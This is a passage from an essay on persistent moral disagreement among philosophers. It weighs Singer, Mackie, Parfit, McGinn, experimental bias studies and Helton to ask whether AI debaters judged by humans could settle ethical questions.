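Singer does not argue for premise 1, and remarks that "Those who disagree need read no further." To illustrate premise 2, he imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that he ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy. Premise 2 looks harmless, but it makes no allowance for distance or for the number of other people who could help, so it covers every stranger whom a donation could save. In its strong form, it may require people to give until giving more would cause them and their dependents as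 much suffering as it would relieve. Singer also offers a weaker version, that we ought to prevent something *very* bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks even this would transform our lives, since new clothes bought to look well dressed are not morally significant.

Luczak (2025) reviews fifty years of replies to the argument. Most opponents reject premise 2 and many reject premise 3, but apparently no one has directly argued that the conclusion doesn't follow. Critics even affirm that the argument is valid while rejecting it. Chalmers's account would lead us to expect this pattern.

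Suppose Alice defends Singer in a debate game and Bob opposes. Bob first argues that morality cannot demand that people give away nearly everything they have, so premise 2 must be false. He agrees that the child in the pond must be rescued, but only because one rescue requires so little sacrifice. Alice can answer, as Singer did, that the conclusion follows from the principle however strange it looks, and that people's usual judgments have no bearing on whether it is true. She can add that Bob has drawn the limit of duty at a point that suits people with money.

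Bob now needs a reason that doesn't look like self-interest, and Timmerman (2015), in *Sometimes there is nothing wrong with letting a child drown*, gives one. Singer's walker meets one child on one day. Someone who followed premise 2 would be more like a person who constantly pulls children out of ponds and gives up anything in life that matters less than a child's life. Timmerman thinks common sense allows this person to stop sometimes. If so, premise 2 is false even for ponds, Singer's own example.

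Alice can reply in two ways. She can insist that the hundredth child has as strong a claim as the first, and that we excuse the exhausted rescuer without thinking that stopping was right. Or she can concede a limit and weaken the premise, so that people must prevent very bad things only until doing so would take over their lives. Even under the weaker premise, most people in rich countries would be acting wrongly, because they give far less than that. Bowden (2024) also thinks Timmerman's objection may deserve some weight, but argues that it does not undermine Singer's argument.

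Suppose Alice weakens the premise. Bob can reply that nobody has to do more than a fair share. If everyone gave a little, the refugees would have enough, and Bob need not make up for other people's failure to give. Alice returns to the pond, adds some idle bystanders, and asks whether their idleness makes it all right for Bob to walk on. Singer thought that asking this was enough to show that it is absurd to let numbers reduce a duty. Bob can agree that he would still have a duty to save the child, but say that this is because the child is so near. Alice says that distance cannot matter to anyone who takes an impartial view. Bob says that morality is not impartial in that way, since parents may favor their own children, and now they are arguing about impartiality.

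Both positions have improved. Alice's principle now has a limit, and Bob has had to say what justifies the limit of duty. But Alice and Bob can both still reply, and each new reply depends on a premise at least as disputable as the one it was meant to defend.

A judge decides a debate game, so Bob does not need to concede. Chalmers points out that an argument with a deniable premise can still have what he calls dialectical power, meaning that it might persuade an undecided listener even if a committed opponent holds out. Singer's argument plainly has some, since it inspired the founders of Giving What We Can, and 11,083 people have taken that organization's pledge to give away 10 percent of their income. So argument can change what people believe and do about a moral question without settling it.

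Alice and Bob's dispute keeps coming back to whether a tired rescuer may go home, and a judge can answer that only by intuition. Two judges who hear the same debate might answer differently without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

### An ideal debate with no winner

Peter van Inwagen, whose view Chalmers takes as a starting point, is more pessimistic. Chalmers quotes him as calling disagreement in philosophy "pervasive and irresoluble". Van Inwagen says that physicists also disagree at the frontier of their subject but have a large body of settled theory behind it, whereas the frontier of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it". The few theses that most philosophers accept, he says, are denials of particular theories.

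Van Inwagen also has a test for whether a philosophical argument succeeds, and it closely resembles the debate game with perfect players. According to the Gifford Archives' summary of his lectures on the problem of evil, an ideal proponent presents the argument to an audience of ideal agnostics, who begin neutral about its conclusion, and an ideal critic points out any weaknesses. The argument fails if the proponent can't convince the audience, however long the debate lasts. According to *Philosophical success* (Hanna, 2014), van Inwagen thinks every philosophical argument for a substantive conclusion fails.

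If that is right, it counts directly against the debate game, because no improvement in the debaters would help. But nobody has watched an ideal debate, and Chalmers replies that philosophers' actual disputes fall far short of showing how one would end, since human beings are so far from ideal. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, find the test itself puzzling, because van Inwagen rejects two stricter tests on the ground that no philosophical argument would pass them, and then adopts one that, by his own account, no argument for an interesting thesis passes either.

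Van Inwagen's test also differs from the debate game in that his audience may remain undecided, while a judge in the game has to name a winner. This should worry the game's designers, because the judge may pick Alice for arguing slightly better without having any good reason to believe Alice's answer.

### No truth, no knowledge or no agreement

Some philosophers treat moral disagreement as evidence against objective moral values. The best-known argument is J. L. Mackie's, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie points out that moral codes vary between societies, between periods and between groups within a society. Scientists disagree too, but we can usually explain this by speculative conclusions drawn from too little evidence. Mackie thinks people disagree about morality because their convictions reflect the way of life they already take part in. For example, he thinks people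 approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If this explains moral beliefs better than the idea that people perceive objective values, mostly badly, then we have little reason to think that such values exist.

Defenders of objective values often answer that societies share basic principles and apply them in different circumstances. This explains some of the differences in their moral views, but Mackie had already replied that people often react to particular practices without deriving their reaction from any general principle.

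A better reply is that persistent disagreement about a question can't by itself show that the question has no true answer. Philosophers have argued about the existence of God for as long as they have argued about ethics, and hardly anyone infers that there is no fact about whether God exists. Chalmers has some sympathy for anti-realism about ethics, but he notes that it would not explain why philosophers also haven't agreed on whether moral realism is true.

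Mackie's defenders can fairly say that his argument depends on how people come by their moral beliefs, not on disagreement alone. But this makes the argument a poor fit for disputes among philosophers. Differences in way of life might explain why a polygamous society and a monogamous one differ over marriage, but they explain much less well why two colleagues with similar upbringings and politics differ over consequentialism.

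In "Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise" (2008), Sarah McGrath argues that many of our beliefs about controversial moral questions are not knowledge, even if they are true. She argues that your belief is not knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are, and that many of these beliefs meet that condition. Her argument does not apply to beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that slavery is wrong.

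Ribeiro (2011), in *Philosophy and Disagreement*, begins with disputes in which one side is clearly better placed, for example because only that side has looked at the thermometer, studied biology, or managed to follow a forty-step proof. In what Ribeiro calls hard cases, both sides are intelligent and well educated, and they know each other's arguments. Either side could accuse the other of some hidden defect with equal justice. Disputes between ethicists about normative theory look like hard cases.

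Adam Elga, who devised the example of the always-agreeing advisers, has a reply that applies to McGrath's argument. He argues that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so each has grounds for thinking the other less reliable on the whole subject. This reasoning may describe how people on each side think, but it lets anyone dismiss an opponent merely for disagreeing often enough. A neutral judge also couldn't use it without first taking a side.

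Chalmers offers a more promising reply. He thinks a good argument can sometimes give one person knowledge even if equally able people reject it. He would still know that he is conscious, for example, even if many philosophers denied that consciousness exists. But few disputed moral claims are as evident as that. Chalmers also accepts that a community whose experts are seriously divided does not collectively know the answer. A society that used debate to answer moral questions would presumably want shared knowledge, which one judge's private insight would not provide.

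People often run three claims together when they appeal to moral disagreement:

| Claim | Who comes closest to arguing for it | What it would mean for a moral debate |
|---|---|---|
| There is no moral truth | Mackie | No answer is objectively correct, though everyone might still accept the same one |
| Argument cannot find moral truth | McGrath, for controversial questions | The winning answer may be true, but the debate does not let anyone know that it is |
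| Argument cannot produce agreement | Chalmers, for arguments so far | Informed judges go on choosing different winners |

If there is no moral truth, then argument cannot find it, but otherwise none of these claims entails another. People might all come to share the same attitudes even if there were no moral truth. Argument might also lead people to agree on something false. And one person might prove a moral truth from premises that everyone else denies. According to Ribeiro, the same disagreements can support either relativism, on which moral claims hold only relative to some set of standards, or skepticism, on which there is a truth that we can't identify.

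The history of philosophy bears most directly on whether argument produces agreement. The clearest prediction of the method explanation is also about agreement: argument would not produce it among anyone. Chalmers's evidence does not establish this, because it shows only that argument has not produced agreement among the people who have tried it.

### What abler debaters would do

The method explanation predicts that stronger AI debaters will find more and better positions on moral questions without settling on a single answer. They will eliminate bad versions of each theory faster, but whenever one debater finds an objection, its opponent will find a premise to reject and a refined theory that does not need that premise.

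The philosopher Dan Kaufman thinks the history of philosophical disputes makes it obvious that they will never yield an agreed "pile of truths". He was objecting to colleagues who use AI in their research, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026). One reader, A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, replied that philosophers do accumulate knowledge of which arguments fail and which problems each theory faces. Much of this work consists of trying objections against a view until one succeeds, then altering the view and starting again. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at this and probably to surpass people, because people are mainly limited by the number of combinations.

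In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog expects that AI systems resembling extremely sharp philosophers would be far from converging, as philosophers are now. Perhaps an ideal Kantian would be no better or worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian, in which case training for skill would favor neither view. Bentham's Bulldog presents this only as a possibility, and gives odds of about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

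Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) goes further and suggests that more reflection could drive people apart. Two people who walk ten meters from the same spot in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction will put them far apart. On this view, people agree about morality as much as they do partly because nobody has reflected for very long. Even two people who became utilitarians would have to agree on what well-being is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason why people with different starting intuitions and ways of reflecting would all give the same answers.

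This reasoning works best if moral realism is false. Forethought accepts that if there are moral truths, people with superintelligent advisers are more likely to end up with the same beliefs about them, and doubts mainly that they would act on those beliefs. The walk is also only an analogy, and it can't show whether reflection on ethics is more like wandering or more like climbing, which is the point in dispute. Walkers climbing a mountain they can all see may start far apart and still meet at the top.

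In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that there is a single moral truth for people to converge on. When we ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, we are extending moral practices we developed for other cases, and there may be no single correct way to extend them. Teaching an AI system to reason well about ethics might then be less like teaching it mathematics and more like bringing it up in a culture. People from different cultures, or even from the same one, might want it brought up differently.

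Debate could still be useful even if argument does not settle moral questions. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* warns against hoping for universal moral agreement but supports debate between AI systems as a way of deliberating towards reflective equilibrium. People who train an AI system could use debate to work out a more coherent version of their own morality. This is a much more modest aim than finding the correct answers to moral questions, and two groups could each achieve it and still reach opposite answers about the rowing club.

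This prediction can be tested in the debate game. In the vacation example, Alice resigned once she had nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. On factual questions, the debater with the false answer should reach that point more reliably as debaters improve. If the method explanation is right, this trend should not appear on the central questions of ethics, because a better debater will always have another premise to deny, and some judges will be willing to deny it too.

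## The case that human arguers were too limited

According to the limits explanation, people have not converged in ethics because the arguers were short of time, biased, paid to keep arguing, or facing questions too hard for them. An arguer who denies one premise after another may have one of these limits, or the question may be one that argument cannot settle. An AI debater might share some of these limits and not others, so each limit needs separate evidence on whether it applies to AI.

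### Parfit's hopes for a young subject

Derek Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by suggesting that ethics has barely begun, in a passage Rosen quotes in *Non-Religious Ethics?* (2013). Parfit thought that belief in God had prevented "the free development of moral reasoning", and that open disbelief by a majority was recent and incomplete. By his reckoning, many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since about 1960. Nobody could yet predict whether people would all come to agree, as they do in mathematics, so he thought it was "not irrational to have high hopes".

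If this is right, the relevant record of failure covers less than seventy years, rather than two thousand. That is not long for a hard problem. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, although they agreed throughout on what would count as a proof, and moral philosophers have no comparable agreement.

Rosen doubts that religious belief stopped people from reasoning about ethics. On the dominant view in Western Christianity, God commands what people can also recognize as good by their own reason, which is why Catholic thinkers felt free to take so much from Aristotle. Secular people also disagree about life and death, justice and equality. The PhilPapers results support Rosen on this point, since most respondents were atheists or leaned that way, yet they still split over normative theory.

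Parfit did more than hope. In *On What Matters*, he tried to show that three rival approaches already lead to the same place. The book grew out of lectures called "Climbing the Mountain", and the idea is that climbers who start on different sides will meet at the top. The climbers are Kant's ethics, consequentialism and contractualism, which bases morality on principles that people could agree to. In outline, the argument runs:

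1. Kant held that we must never treat people merely as a means. Parfit takes this to rule out treating them in ways to which they could not consent.
2. After many revisions, this becomes a test for principles: we should all act on those that every person could rationally choose as laws for everyone.
3. The only principles that pass this test are those that would make things go best if they were laws for everyone.
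4. So everyone ought to follow those principles.

The conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism, which judges acts by whether they follow the rules that have the best results. Parfit calls the combined view the Triple Theory. It would give the two sides in the rowing club case a single question to argue about, which is whether things go best when people keep secret promises to the dying.

Parfit wrote that if we cannot resolve our moral disagreements, we have reason to doubt that there are any true moral principles.

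Rosen thinks that neither Kant nor the consequentialists arrive at the theory on which Parfit says they converge. When Kant says that the victim of a lying promise cannot agree to it, the German verb means to match, as two watches agree when they show the same time, rather than to consent. Parfit also discards Kant's theory of freedom, most of his particular moral judgments, and his belief that happiness is good only if deserved. Followers of Kant who keep these beliefs have no reason to accept Parfit's revised principle as their own.

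The consequentialist faces a simpler problem when breaking a rule would do more good than keeping it, even after we count the damage to the rule itself. If the theory permits the breach, it is ordinary consequentialism, and if it forbids the breach, something other than consequences must matter. Rosen adds that Parfit never specifies what it means for things to "go best", so people who accept the Triple Theory could still disagree about what to aim for.

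Virtue ethics, the most popular theory in the 2020 survey, is not among the three theories Parfit tried to reconcile. Henry Sidgwick had tried something similar in the nineteenth century, arguing that common-sense morality, once made coherent, supports utilitarianism. Both philosophers revised rival views until they fitted together, but defenders of the original views could reject the revisions, just as they could reject an argument by denying one of its premises.

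Still, a shortage of time would hold back a project like Parfit's attempt to reconcile rival moral theories. It took one exceptionally dedicated philosopher decades, and critics are slow to answer a book of that size. AI systems could draft many such reconciliations, and objections to each, in a day. If a shortage of time is what keeps philosophers from agreeing, the good objections should eventually run out.

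### Questions that human minds may not fit

More time would not help if people lack the right kind of mind. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) imagines intelligent beings who cannot conceive of empty space inside an object. They see objects divide and compress, and they wonder how this is possible. The answer is that objects consist of atoms with gaps between them, but these beings can't form that thought, so what we regard as simple science is a deep metaphysical mystery to them.

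McGinn suspects that we are in the same position with consciousness, free will and the self. He conjectures that people understand things by finding their parts and the rules by which the parts combine. This method works well in physics, grammar and geometry, but not for consciousness. On this view, we fail at philosophy because we lack the natural ability for it, just as we lack the natural ability to fly.

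On this account, whether a question is unanswerable depends on the mind trying to answer it. McGinn allows that differently built minds might find our philosophical problems as easy as elementary geometry, but also that some problems might defeat every mind. An AI system could be such a differently built mind, but present systems learn largely from human writing and may absorb human ways of dividing up a problem. If an AI system did solve a problem that humans cannot, its methods might be inconceivable to us even in outline, as McGinn says of any such mind, and a human judge could then not tell its insight from nonsense.

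McGinn's theory is difficult to use as an explanation of moral disagreement because he does not think ethics is beyond us. He classes ethics and politics as "issues", which people can dispute but no scientific theory could answer, and he lists them among the subjects philosophers could continue with even if he is right about the rest. Elsewhere, he argues that people know moral truths innately and without evidence from experience, much as they know logic and mathematics. He thinks the hard part is explaining how they could, since facts about what ought to be don't act on our senses ("Retinae do not resonate to the right"). So his theory covers a puzzle in metaethics, and anyone who wants to use it to explain the split between consequentialists and deontologists has to extend it.

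A more modest limit on human ability fits ethics better. To reach reflective equilibrium about the rowing club, a person would have to compare their verdict on it with their verdicts on thousands of other cases about promises, secrecy and rescue. Nobody can keep that many in mind. The limit here is mental capacity rather than a lack of the right concepts, and computers might overcome it.

As a test, McGinn imagines that in a million years the sciences are complete but philosophers are still having today's disputes. He predicts that this will happen, and thinks it would then seem obvious that human minds are not suited to philosophy. But the method explanation also predicts that the disputes will continue, so the test can't favor McGinn's explanation over it. Other philosophers doubt his reasons too. Diana Pérez argues that his case from the specialized structure of the mind is inconclusive.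 A Professor Daly, quoted in the blog post *Philosophy and Progress*, finds it rather too convenient that the classic problems should be beyond us while everything else philosophers do is within our reach.

### Judgments that depend on the order of the cases

The evidence that bias affects philosophers is much better. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have twice tested whether expertise protects moral judgments from influences nobody would defend.

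In the earlier study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented pairs of moral cases in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. One pair was the trolley problem and the footbridge case. Another concerned moral luck, such as two equally drunk drivers, only one of whom kills somebody. The order changed people's judgments by similar amounts in all three groups. People who first considered pushing a man off the footbridge tended to condemn it and then to condemn turning the trolley as well, while those who first considered turning the trolley tended to accept it but still condemned the push.

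The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers endorsed. After judging the cases, they answered a question about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard justification for turning the trolley but not pushing the man. Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) reports that 62 percent of philosophers endorsed it after seeing the trolley case first, compared with 46 percent after seeing the footbridge case first. When the order of two pairs of cases pushed philosophers in the same direction, the figures were 70 and 28 percent. Among ethicists with philosophy doctorates, they were 62 and 29 percent. Schwitzgebel concludes that in cases like these, philosophers use their skill mainly to find principles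 that justify judgments that have other causes.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to remove the bias. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a randomly chosen half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. That half took about twice as long as the others.

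Everyone rated turning the trolley on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. They also rated either pushing the man or dropping someone through a trapdoor with a lever. The average rating for turning the trolley was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the order alone moved the act from slightly good to slightly bad. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The order moved ratings of the trapdoor (0.31) and the push (0.18) less. It also changed how many people gave both acts the same rating:

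| Who gave the ratings | Percent rating both acts the same, trolley first | Percent rating both acts the same, trolley second |
|---|---|---|
| All participants who saw the push | 24 | 45 |
| All participants who saw the trapdoor | 46 | 70 |
| Philosophy professors specializing in ethics | 26 | 56 |
| All other philosophers | 42 | 52 |

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no group whose expertise protected it from the influence of order. Ethicists seemed the most affected, but there were only 99 of them in this comparison, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be chance. Philosophers who claimed expertise on trolley problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, shifted about as much as the rest. The instructions to reflect made people less likely to rate the two acts the same, but did not detectably reduce the influence of order.

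Wording had an even larger effect. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One program would save 200 for certain, while another had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the programs were described by how many people would die, but only 32 percent did when they were described by how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 percent.

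The 2015 study did not reproduce the effect of order on principles. Fifty-nine percent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after seeing the trolley case first, and 62 percent did after seeing it second. Too few of them took the test under conditions like the original ones to show whether the earlier result was a fluke. Schwitzgebel's claim that philosophers choose principles to fit their judgments therefore has weaker support than the finding that order affects those judgments.

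*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, reports results slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested five kinds of framing in an experiment whose analysis they had registered in advance. Moral philosophers were again biased overall, and not significantly less so than laypeople. By a strict standard, philosophers were swayed only by whether the outcomes of a disaster were described in terms of people being saved or people dying. Laypeople also responded to whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers who would live or the fisherman who would die, though Horvath and Wiegmann accept that this result would not survive a correction for running several tests. Earlier researchers had reported that philosophers judge an act differently depending on who performs it, but Horvath and Wiegmann found no sign of this bias.

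Such biases may not explain much lasting disagreement. The order in which two cases are presented pushes everyone's judgment the same way, and only for a few minutes, so it can't by itself explain why a Kantian and a utilitarian disagree for forty years. A bias could explain that only if it lasted and affected people differently.

Michael Otsuka, replying to Schwitzgebel's post, suggested how this might happen. Many philosophers think it permissible to turn a trolley onto a track that loops back, even though the trolley then has to be stopped by hitting a person on the loop. Otsuka wonders whether they think so only because the case first appeared alongside the ordinary trolley problem. When he presented a similar case to students after the footbridge case, most of those with an opinion thought turning the trolley was wrong. The order in which the cases were published might therefore have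 shaped what a whole field finds intuitive. Schwitzgebel answered that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the author's final view. That momentary bias leads to lasting disagreement is still a conjecture.

Developers could at least detect this kind of bias in an AI debater. They can give one copy of the system the footbridge case first and another copy the trolley case first, then compare the answers. They can't run the same test on a single philosopher, who would remember the cases from the first round. Comparing the copies' answers would reveal an inconsistency, but it wouldn't show which answer to keep.

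### What philosophers gain by disagreeing

Philosophers also have professional reasons not to converge. They build careers by publishing, and journals have little reason to publish a paper that only agrees with Singer, but they may publish a new objection to him or a new reply to that objection. After a philosopher has defended a theory for twenty years, their reputation and their students' projects may depend on it, which makes it harder to concede that the theory is wrong. Disagreement could therefore persist even if one side had the better arguments.

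This is an inference from how the job works, and no one has shown how much difference it makes. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes a related obstacle. Philosophers have copied the scientific practice of dividing large questions into smaller, tractable ones, but they are very wary of taking one another's findings for granted. Unless they build on one another's answers to the smaller questions, they can't combine those answers to resolve the large ones.

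Scientists also need novelty and dislike abandoning their theories, but they converge anyway because evidence makes some positions too embarrassing to hold. So incentives probably prolong disagreement only where nothing else forces people to concede. A more direct reason to doubt that incentives explain the disagreement is that philosophers who don't specialize in ethics are also divided over normative theories, though they have no career staked on one.

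### A method with no signal that it has finished

Wei Dai's version of the limits explanation depends less on any particular human failing. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Someone who wonders whether insects matter morally can notice that the case is unfamiliar, feel confused, and slowly reason towards an answer instead of applying an old habit. Dai sees no reason to think any problem is beyond this method in principle, but it is so slow that a person could spend a lifetime on many of these problems without gaining much confidence in an answer.

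It therefore makes sense to use philosophy to find faster ways of answering questions. People once tried to answer questions about nature by philosophy alone, then worked out how to do science, which let them answer those questions far more quickly. On this view, nobody has yet found a faster method for the central questions of ethics.

Dai suggests that there may be no fixed number of debate rounds that would settle *all* philosophical problems. Each problem might still have its own number, perhaps forty for one and forty million for another. In the theorem behind the debate game, the length of the question limits the number of statements needed. Without such a limit, a judge who stops every debate at the fortieth statement will be right about some questions and wrong about others, and can't tell which.

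The imaginary computer that can revise its answers is a "general Turing machine", an idea Dai takes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, gives its answer and stops, but a general one may keep running forever, even after its last revision.

Such a machine can solve problems that ordinary computers cannot. For example, no ordinary computer can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running. The revising machine writes "no" and starts running the program. If the program stops, the machine changes its answer to "yes". It revises at most once, and its final answer is always right. But anyone who sees "no" after a million steps cannot tell whether this is the final answer or the program is about to stop.

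If ethics is like this, informed arguers will eventually reach the right answer about the rowing club and keep it forever. But nobody will know when they have reached it, because agreement before the last revision looks the same as agreement after it. Rosen observes, for example, that people in the ancient world were as united in thinking slavery justifiable as we are in condemning it, and they might reasonably have taken their agreement for convergence.

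The same feature makes Dai's account very hard to test, because however long philosophers disagree, the last revision may still be to come. Dai's comparison also assumes that there is a last revision. Another machine might switch between "clinic" and "club" forever, which is roughly what the method explanation predicts, and no finite period of observation could distinguish the two machines with certainty. If revisions became steadily rarer, that would be some evidence, but not proof, that the answers were settling. One commenter on Dai's post rejected the assumption of a last revision, arguing that philosophers are good at asking questions and cutting off manageable pieces for others to answer, but terrible at answering questions themselves.

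Dai's account raises a further problem for the model that would stand in for the human judge. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both as one learns. A machine might learn to imitate the evaluation. Proposing arguments is harder to imitate because there are few examples to learn from, and the changes are harder still because they happen inside people's heads. A model trained to predict people's current verdicts could therefore keep judging debates by standards that people would have later revised.

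### Why better philosophers have not agreed more

If philosophers disagree because of human limits, less limited philosophers should disagree less. Nobody has found that they do. Specialists in normative ethics lean further towards deontology than their colleagues, but they remain divided. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, the output of professional philosophy has grown over the long term without visible convergence. Agreement on normative theory may even have fallen. Reviewing *On What Matters* in the London Review of Books, Allan Gibbard recalls that leading moral philosophers widely accepted utilitarianism or something close to it in the 1960s. In a 2020 survey of the profession, only about 31 percent of philosophers favored any form of consequentialism. A recollection about leading figures is not comparable with a survey of the profession, but the apparent fall in agreement counts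 against Parfit, and it covers nearly the whole period in which he thought secular ethics had been a serious subject.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite evidence that philosophical training improves reasoning, or at least that philosophers reason better to begin with. In one study, philosophers did unusually well on short math problems designed to tempt people into a wrong answer. In another, philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. If philosophers reason better than other people and still don't converge, a general lack of reasoning skill is probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

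The objection is much weaker against the claim that bias limited human arguers. Order and wording swayed experts about as much as everyone else, so we can learn little about what less biased arguers would do by comparing experts with less expert people.

It also fails against McGinn's kind of barrier. If beings could not conceive of gaps inside objects, the cleverest of them would make no more progress with the puzzle of division than the dullest. But someone who relies on this reply cannot use the human record as support, because the record would look the same whether the barrier was in human minds or in the questions.

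Defenders of the limits explanation can always say that philosophers have not improved enough. They may be right, but their explanation would be more convincing if small improvements had brought small gains in agreement. The possible causes are also hard to separate in people, because a philosopher with more training usually has more years in the field, a larger reputation to protect and a firmer commitment to a theory.

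Experimenters could vary these limits one at a time in AI debaters. If time is the main limit, longer debates between the same systems should bring judges closer together on moral questions. If capacity is the main limit, stronger systems should bring judges closer together in debates of the same length. If bias is to blame, agreement should rise when experimenters balance the order and wording of the cases, even if the debaters become no more capable.

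## The case that partial agreement is enough

The method explanation and the limits explanation both treat philosophers' disagreement as a failure and offer a cause for it. Some philosophers doubt that it is much of a failure, arguing either that philosophers have solved more problems than people notice or that agreement was never the right goal. If they are right, AI debaters might be useful without settling the central questions of ethics. They could settle narrower questions and say when they can't settle a question.

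### Solved problems that nobody counts

In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, Stoljar argues that philosophy looks stagnant because people confuse topics with questions. Philosophers have discussed mind and body for centuries, but historians have discussed the fall of Rome for centuries too, and nobody infers that historians make no progress. We should ask whether anyone has answered the particular questions that earlier philosophers posed.

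Stoljar's main example is Descartes's argument that the mind can't be physical. Descartes held that matter is nothing but extension in space, which geometry lets us understand clearly, and argued that nothing like that could think. Later philosophers and scientists came to believe that matter is whatever fills space, and what that is remains an open question. So even if Descartes was right that extension can't produce thought, it doesn't follow that matter can't. Stoljar gives a similar account of David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that seeing any number of green emeralds never makes it rational to conclude that all emeralds are green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume assumed that good evidence must logically guarantee its conclusion, which hardly any philosopher now believes.

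Each of these problems consists of three claims that can't all be true, and one of the claims limits what can be true or reasonable to believe. Philosophers solved both problems by rejecting that claim. Stoljar has no example from ethics, but some moral problems have the same shape. Suppose someone claims that only beings who can reason can be wronged. Newborn babies can't reason, but surely we can wrong them. Few philosophers would now defend the claim about reasoning in such a simple form.

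One could object that a new problem replaces the old one, since we now have to ask what does make it possible to wrong someone. Stoljar answers that this happens in every field. A historian who discovers what caused the Second World War has made progress, even though we can then ask what led to that cause. Van Inwagen's complaint that philosophers agree only on denials doesn't trouble Stoljar either, because anyone who resolves a set of inconsistent claims has to deny one of them.

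Philosophers also disagree about how much progress philosophy makes. Keren's *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* cites a survey in which 46.6 percent of philosophers thought it makes a little and 41.7 percent thought it makes a lot.

Stoljar and Chalmers could agree on most of the history. When arguments eliminate the simple versions of a view but the dispute continues, Chalmers sees the same dispute, while Stoljar sees a solved problem and a new one. Chalmers's way of counting matters more to anyone who wants a moral oracle. The woman with her friend's savings needs an answer to the question she faces now, and learning that philosophers have solved an older one won't help her much.

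### Whether philosophers should agree

Keren accepts that philosophers disagree but denies that this shows a lack of progress. If philosophy has a primary goal, Keren argues, it is to understand philosophical problems rather than to know the answers. Someone who hears an answer from a reliable source may know it with little idea why it is true. Philosophers who disagree about consequentialism may still understand it far better than anyone did two centuries ago.

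Once a system has been trained on the debate game, developers can skip the debate and take the system's first answer. If Keren is right, they would then lose the part that philosophers value. People who read the whole debate might come to understand the question much better, even if the judge chose the wrong winner. But someone who has to act needs more than understanding, and the clinic's patients can't wait for the woman to appreciate the problem more deeply.

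Helton (2024), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, goes further and argues that lasting agreement would be a bad sign. Helton imagines two communities of philosophers, each with thousands of members at a time and lasting centuries or even millennia. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the central questions. For example, they might all accept that morality is wholly about optimizing pleasure and argue only about which version of this view is best. In the other, philosophers defend every position they can think of, including that they themselves do not exist, and no consensus outlives a generation. Helton thinks something seems wrong with the first community, while the second might be flourishing.

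Helton finds that the first community still seems wrong when we stipulate that everyone in it thinks freely, so a suspicion that it punishes dissent doesn't explain the reaction. Unfamiliarity doesn't seem to explain it either, since many philosophers are embarrassed by their own field's disagreements and would welcome a change. Helton grants that agreement need not be a defect in a small or short-lived school of thought, but holds that a community of thousands lasting for centuries would still seem wrong, even if compelling arguments had led its members to agree. Helton uses Sarah McGrath's work to answer the objection that people who reason well should be expected to agree in the end. Even if moral realism is true, people who seek reflective equilibrium may begin with different convictions and remove inconsistencies in different ways, so they may never agree.

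Helton concludes that either a large, long-lived community that agrees on the central questions has some philosophical defect, or our present methods are so unsuitable that they could not succeed however skillfully we used them. Helton calls the second view philosophical primitivism and rejects it as too unappealing.

The argument relies on an intuition about an imaginary case, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that such judgments are sensitive to how the case is presented. Helton also suggests that we can't imagine better methods producing agreement because, in our experience, they haven't. But someone who accepts the limits explanation would say that our experience of human philosophers is weak evidence about more capable ones. The intuition is also weaker when the question is more specific. A community that agreed for a thousand years that slavery is wrong would not seem defective. Helton's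 thesis is compatible with this, because it applies only to the core questions of at least some areas of philosophy.

Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, raises a different doubt, about whether agreement among philosophers would be evidence of truth. Smith starts from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If people judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 people, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each person is right 60 percent of the time, but only about 2 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

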